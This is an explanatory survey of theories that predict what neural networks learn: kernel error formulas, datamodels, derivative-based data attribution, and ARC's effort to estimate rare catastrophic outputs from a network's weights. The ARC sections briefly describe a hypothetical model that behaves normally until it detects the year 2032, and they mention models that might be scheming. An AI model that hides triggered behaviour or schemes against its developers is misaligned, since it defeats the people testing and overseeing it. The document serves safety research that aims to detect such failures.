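Simon and colleagues expect a theory they call "learning mechanics". It would predict averages such as the test loss, and broad features of training such as the order in which a network learns things. They compare deep linear networks and kernel models to the hydrogen atom, which is simple enough for physicists to solve exactly. They want predictions that follow from the rules of training and closely match experiments in typical cases, and they care less about worst-case guarantees.

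Kernel models, such as the infinitely wide network with a fixed kernel, provide one of the clearest successes. The infinite-width formula gives the mean prediction for a particular dataset. To find the average test error over random datasets of the same size, one needs much less information. The kernel and the distribution of inputs together define a list of patterns, each with a strength λᵢ that measures how readily the model learns it. For N examples with noiseless labels, one first finds the number κ for which

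Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = N.

On average, the model then learns a fraction Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of pattern i, and its squared test error is about

Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² / (1 − Σ Lᵢ²/N),

where vᵢ is the amount of pattern i in the true function. Blake Bordelon, Abdulkadir Canatar and Cengiz Pehlevan derived this kind of formula in 2020 and confirmed it in experiments on handwritten digits.

Suppose there are 20 patterns of strength 1 and 1,000 of strength 0.01. With 100 examples, κ is about 0.112, so the model learns 90% of each strong pattern and 8% of each weak one. The error is 1.3% of the true function's variance if that function consists of strong patterns, and 109% if it consists of weak ones, which is slightly worse than always predicting zero. The model needs about 520 examples to learn half of each weak pattern.

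This can partly explain a bad outcome. If the shortcut is a strong pattern and the core feature a weak one, the formula shows why the model relies on the shortcut and roughly how much data would change that. But the formula assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. To predict how a model trained only on cows on grass would do on cows on sand, one would have to specify a new test distribution and redo the calculation.

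The programme does not yet predict scaling laws for deep learning in general, and Simon and colleagues list this as an open direction. In large language models, the part of the loss that more data can remove falls roughly as D^(−α), where D is the amount of data. Halving this part takes 1,024 times as much data if α is 0.1, but only about 320 times as much if α is 0.12. Developers estimate such exponents by training small models and extrapolating. For kernel models, the exponent follows from how quickly the strengths λᵢ and the amounts vᵢ decrease along the list.

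They also expect the theory to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of realistic networks. This limits its use for explaining bad outcomes in toy problems, which are small and handcrafted. A mature learning mechanics might predict the loss of a large language model well and still fail to predict how a network behaves in a maze where the cheese has been moved.

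### What an average can hide

Suppose a theory predicts that a model's average loss is 0.5 and is accurate to within 1%, so the margin of error is 0.005. If the model behaves terribly on one input in 100,000, with a loss of 10 on those inputs, this adds only 0.0001 to the average. That is a fiftieth of the margin of error, so the problem would be barely detectable even if the theory were fifty times more accurate.

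An average over training runs can mislead too. It would for the 100 BERT copies, because their accuracy on sentences with subject and object swapped varied widely.

A theorist could avoid both problems by predicting the frequency of a particular failure. Simon and colleagues argue for a less direct safety benefit. They hope a theory will identify the variables that matter in large models, which would give regulators clearer terms to work with and the study of networks' internal mechanisms a firmer basis. These advances would be useful, but they wouldn't necessarily tell a developer whether a particular model will fail on rare inputs.

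### Learning how the data affect a prediction

Another way to reduce the problem is to hold the architecture, initialisation, algorithm and loss fixed and study only the effect of the dataset. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this by learning to predict the outcome of training from examples. They chose a target photograph and trained many networks, each on a random half of the training set. For each network they recorded the margin on the target, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

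They then fitted a linear function, called a datamodel, to the results. It starts from a constant and adds a fixed amount for each training image that is present. The fitting used a penalty that pushes most of these amounts to zero. The datamodel's only input is which images the training set includes, not what they show.

For CIFAR-10, they trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the 50,000 training images. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight could train them all in about a week. They used the same networks for every target, because testing a trained network on another photograph takes almost no compute.

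To check the datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues drew new random halves of the training set, trained 100 networks on each and averaged their margins. The correlation between predicted and actual averages was above 0.99. It is this high partly because it pools many photographs, some easier than others, but the relation also held for individual photographs. A sum works surprisingly well, given that each network goes through hundreds of nonlinear training steps. Averaging over 100 networks removes most of the variation between seeds, so a datamodel predicts the mean of the distribution of learned functions at one input, but not its spread.

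Datamodels also predicted the effect of removing images on purpose. Across many such removals, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in margin was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for a set of satellite photographs. Ilyas and colleagues then used datamodels to find predictions that depend on very little data. For about half of the test photographs they examined, removing some 200 well-chosen training images, or 0.4% of the dataset, made newly trained networks wrong on average. For a fifth of the photographs, removing fewer than 40 was enough. They confirmed most of these cases by retraining.

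A datamodel can give a limited explanation of a bad outcome. If a network mislabels a cow on sand, a datamodel could identify the training photographs responsible. It wouldn't explain why gradient descent gave those photographs so much influence, and if the learning rate changed, someone would have to train a new set of networks to fit another datamodel. It also can't predict the effect of adding photographs from outside the original collection.

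Still, unlike a histogram of runs, a fitted datamodel can make a prediction for any of the 2^50,000 possible subsets of the training images. Each prediction takes only one addition per image, though it is less reliable for subsets very unlike the ones used to fit the datamodel.

### Differentiating through the whole of training

Nobody can train a large language model 300,000 times, so newer methods calculate the effect of the data from a single training run. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the random seed, so that the final network depends only on the dataset. Each training example starts with a weight of 1 in the loss. The method then calculates how fast the trained network's loss on a test input would change if each weight changed slightly.

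The calculation works backwards from the end of training. At each step it uses the chain rule to find how a small change in the network's state would affect the final loss, and how much each example in the batch contributed. Adding up the contributions over all steps gives one derivative per training example. The predicted effect of removing a group of examples is the sum of their derivatives with the sign reversed.

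Ilyas and Engstrom tested this by removing random sets of examples and retraining with the same seed. With 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image network trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, which they fine-tuned to follow instructions. The predictions were less accurate when they removed more data, because the method uses a derivative, which describes only small changes.

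A small example shows how a derivative and a datamodel can differ. Suppose we train the linear model on the cow on grass, (3, 1), and two identical copies of the example (−1, 1), all with label 1, and look at the mean prediction for the cow on sand. We fit the datamodel to many runs in which each copy has an independent 50% chance of being present.

| Copies of (−1, 1) kept | Actual mean prediction | Datamodel | Derivative at the full dataset |
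|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.45 | 1 |
| One | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Neither | −0.8 | −0.35 | 1 |

The datamodel is never exact, because the effects of the two copies aren't additive, but it correctly predicts that the model fails without them. Training fits every example exactly, so giving a copy slightly less weight changes nothing and the derivatives are all zero. The derivative-based method therefore wrongly predicts that removing both copies would be harmless. This case is extreme, because real training usually stops before an exact fit, and the derivatives are then more informative.

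The method also requires smooth training, in which small changes to the data weights cause only small changes in the derivatives. Many standard training routines are not smooth, and making them smooth can take some work.

The amount of computation depends on the number of test inputs. Ilyas and Engstrom need about three to five times the computation of a training run for each input. That is modest for a single puzzling answer, but covering all 60,000 photographs in CIFAR-10 would take as much computation as 180,000 to 300,000 training runs, and the results would apply to only one seed.

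*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by using one backward calculation to handle a weighted sum of many test losses. It measures a limited number of well-chosen sums and estimates the individual derivatives from them. With 500 test inputs and 100 such calculations, each paired with a forward one, the correlation at 1% removal was 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 for a language model fine-tuned on children's stories. Doing all 500 separately gave correlations roughly twice as high, at 0.91 and 0.995.

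### Long runs and other seeds

Fine-tuning runs and training runs for small image networks are both fairly short. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tried the same method on a language model with 86 million weights that learned arithmetic from scratch over 30,518 steps. As the calculation moved backwards through training, the derivatives grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over the whole run. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers only go up to about 10³⁸, so nearly half of the scores overflowed.

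Limiting the growth made all the scores finite, but their correlation with the results of retraining was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, which is close to chance. The method did work over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took a larger model with 152 million weights and studied the 100 steps after each of four starting points, and the correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.99.

Their comparison across runs matters more for the distribution of learned functions. They scored how much the same blocks of training text helped in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and the rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations below 0.09. An explanation such as "the model learned this from that document" may therefore be correct for one network but wrong for another that differs only in its seed.

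Broader categories of data had more consistent effects. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts had unusually large effects, both helpful and harmful, in all of these runs. When Lee and colleagues continued training without any worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. The test problems had the same format as the worked examples, which accounts for some of the difference. A theory of the distribution might therefore do better to predict the effects of kinds of data than those of individual documents.

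### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead starts with an existing network. ARC imagines a detector that labels each of the network's outputs as catastrophic or not, and wants to know how often it would label an output catastrophic over some distribution of inputs, even if this happens too rarely to measure by sampling.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any architecture some procedure can estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as efficiently as sampling. To match 10,000 random inputs, for instance, the procedure may take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its average squared error must be at most one ten-thousandth of the output's variance. It also takes as input an explanation of the network's structure, which may be about as long as the list of weights and need not make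 sense to a human. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer, ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

The procedure must also be "mechanistic", which ARC hasn't formally defined. Roughly, it can never rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones. Suppose a network takes n yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 on all 100 combinations that someone tries. Sampling would put the average output at 1. A mechanistic procedure with no other evidence that the output is ever above zero would put it at 100/2ⁿ. That estimate makes sense for a model that might be scheming, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

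A single neuron shows how to find an average without sampling. Suppose a ReLU neuron has weights 3 and 4, and its two inputs are independent standard normal variables. The weighted sum of its inputs is then normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, so its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. Sampling would need about 85,000 inputs to get within 0.01 of this.

In the next layer, the signals are no longer normally distributed or independent. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by tracking cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with the means and covariances. The higher-order cumulants measure how far the signals depart from a normal distribution. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer and drops all those above a chosen order.

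Wu and colleagues prove that, for fully connected networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm needs less computation than sampling by a factor of about the width, once the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. At width 256, sampling needed about 1,000 times as much computation to match the algorithm's accuracy with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as much with four. With eight, the most elaborate version of the algorithm did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on depth divided by width, the same ratio that controls the corrections to the infinite-width limit.

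The method did especially well on rare events. With enough computation to run about 5,700 inputs, sampling is useless for estimating a probability of one in 570,000, because the event will probably never occur in the sample. The algorithm estimated such probabilities with a typical error below 30%.

The infinite-width theory averages over random weights, but Wu and colleagues average over random inputs, so their results describe one network and not the ensemble.

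### Following structure as training adds it

The method drops the higher cumulants, relying on the network's randomness to keep them small. But random networks aren't useful in themselves, and training can make those cumulants large, even in a two-layer network whose first layer stays random. Dropping them may then ruin the estimate. AIcrowd, which runs a contest with ARC to improve the methods for random networks, says that handling trained networks is the ultimate goal and is "remarkably hard".

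ARC plans to run a second algorithm alongside training to record each new piece of structure as it forms and build up the explanation that the estimator requires. ARC hopes that this would take about as much computation as the training itself. Developers could then train the model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe, even if no catastrophe had ever occurred in a test.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gives a reason to study a network during training and not only afterwards. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its input-output behaviour. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them after training couldn't reveal how the network works internally, but someone who had followed its training might still know.

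ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case in which a network has structure that the estimator must take into account, and the author says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC tried and failed to explain a 432-parameter network in AlgZoo, which suggests how hard this may be.

Real inputs are another obstacle, because the existing algorithms assume a distribution with a formula, such as a normal distribution, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of questions that people ask a chatbot. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that one must learn about such inputs from samples. It argues that this is safe because nature, unlike the model, has not been rewarded in training for looking good. ARC has spent little time on the details, and even less on how to define good and bad outcomes mathematically, which the plan also requires.

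If the plan worked, it could reveal failures that the other approaches would miss. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. This would barely affect the average loss, and a datamodel would help only someone who had already thought of testing that date. An accurate estimate of the probability of catastrophe could include this failure, as long as the input distribution gave the date some small probability and the catastrophe detector recognised the resulting behaviour.

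But the estimate applies to one set of weights, which somebody must first train. A developer can't use it to choose an architecture or dataset before an expensive run, or to learn whether a safe result was typical. Even perfect analyses of ten networks would probably miss a danger that only 1% of seeds produce.

The most general form of the conjecture also covers training runs. ARC states it for any computer program with a time limit, and a training run is such a program, with the seed as its random input. If this version is true, some procedure can estimate the share of seeds that lead to a dangerous network at least as accurately as a histogram of runs that took the same computation. However, the procedure would need an explanation of the training program about as short as the code and dataset. The conjecture is only that such an explanation exists, and ARC has not reported any attempt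 to find one for a training run.
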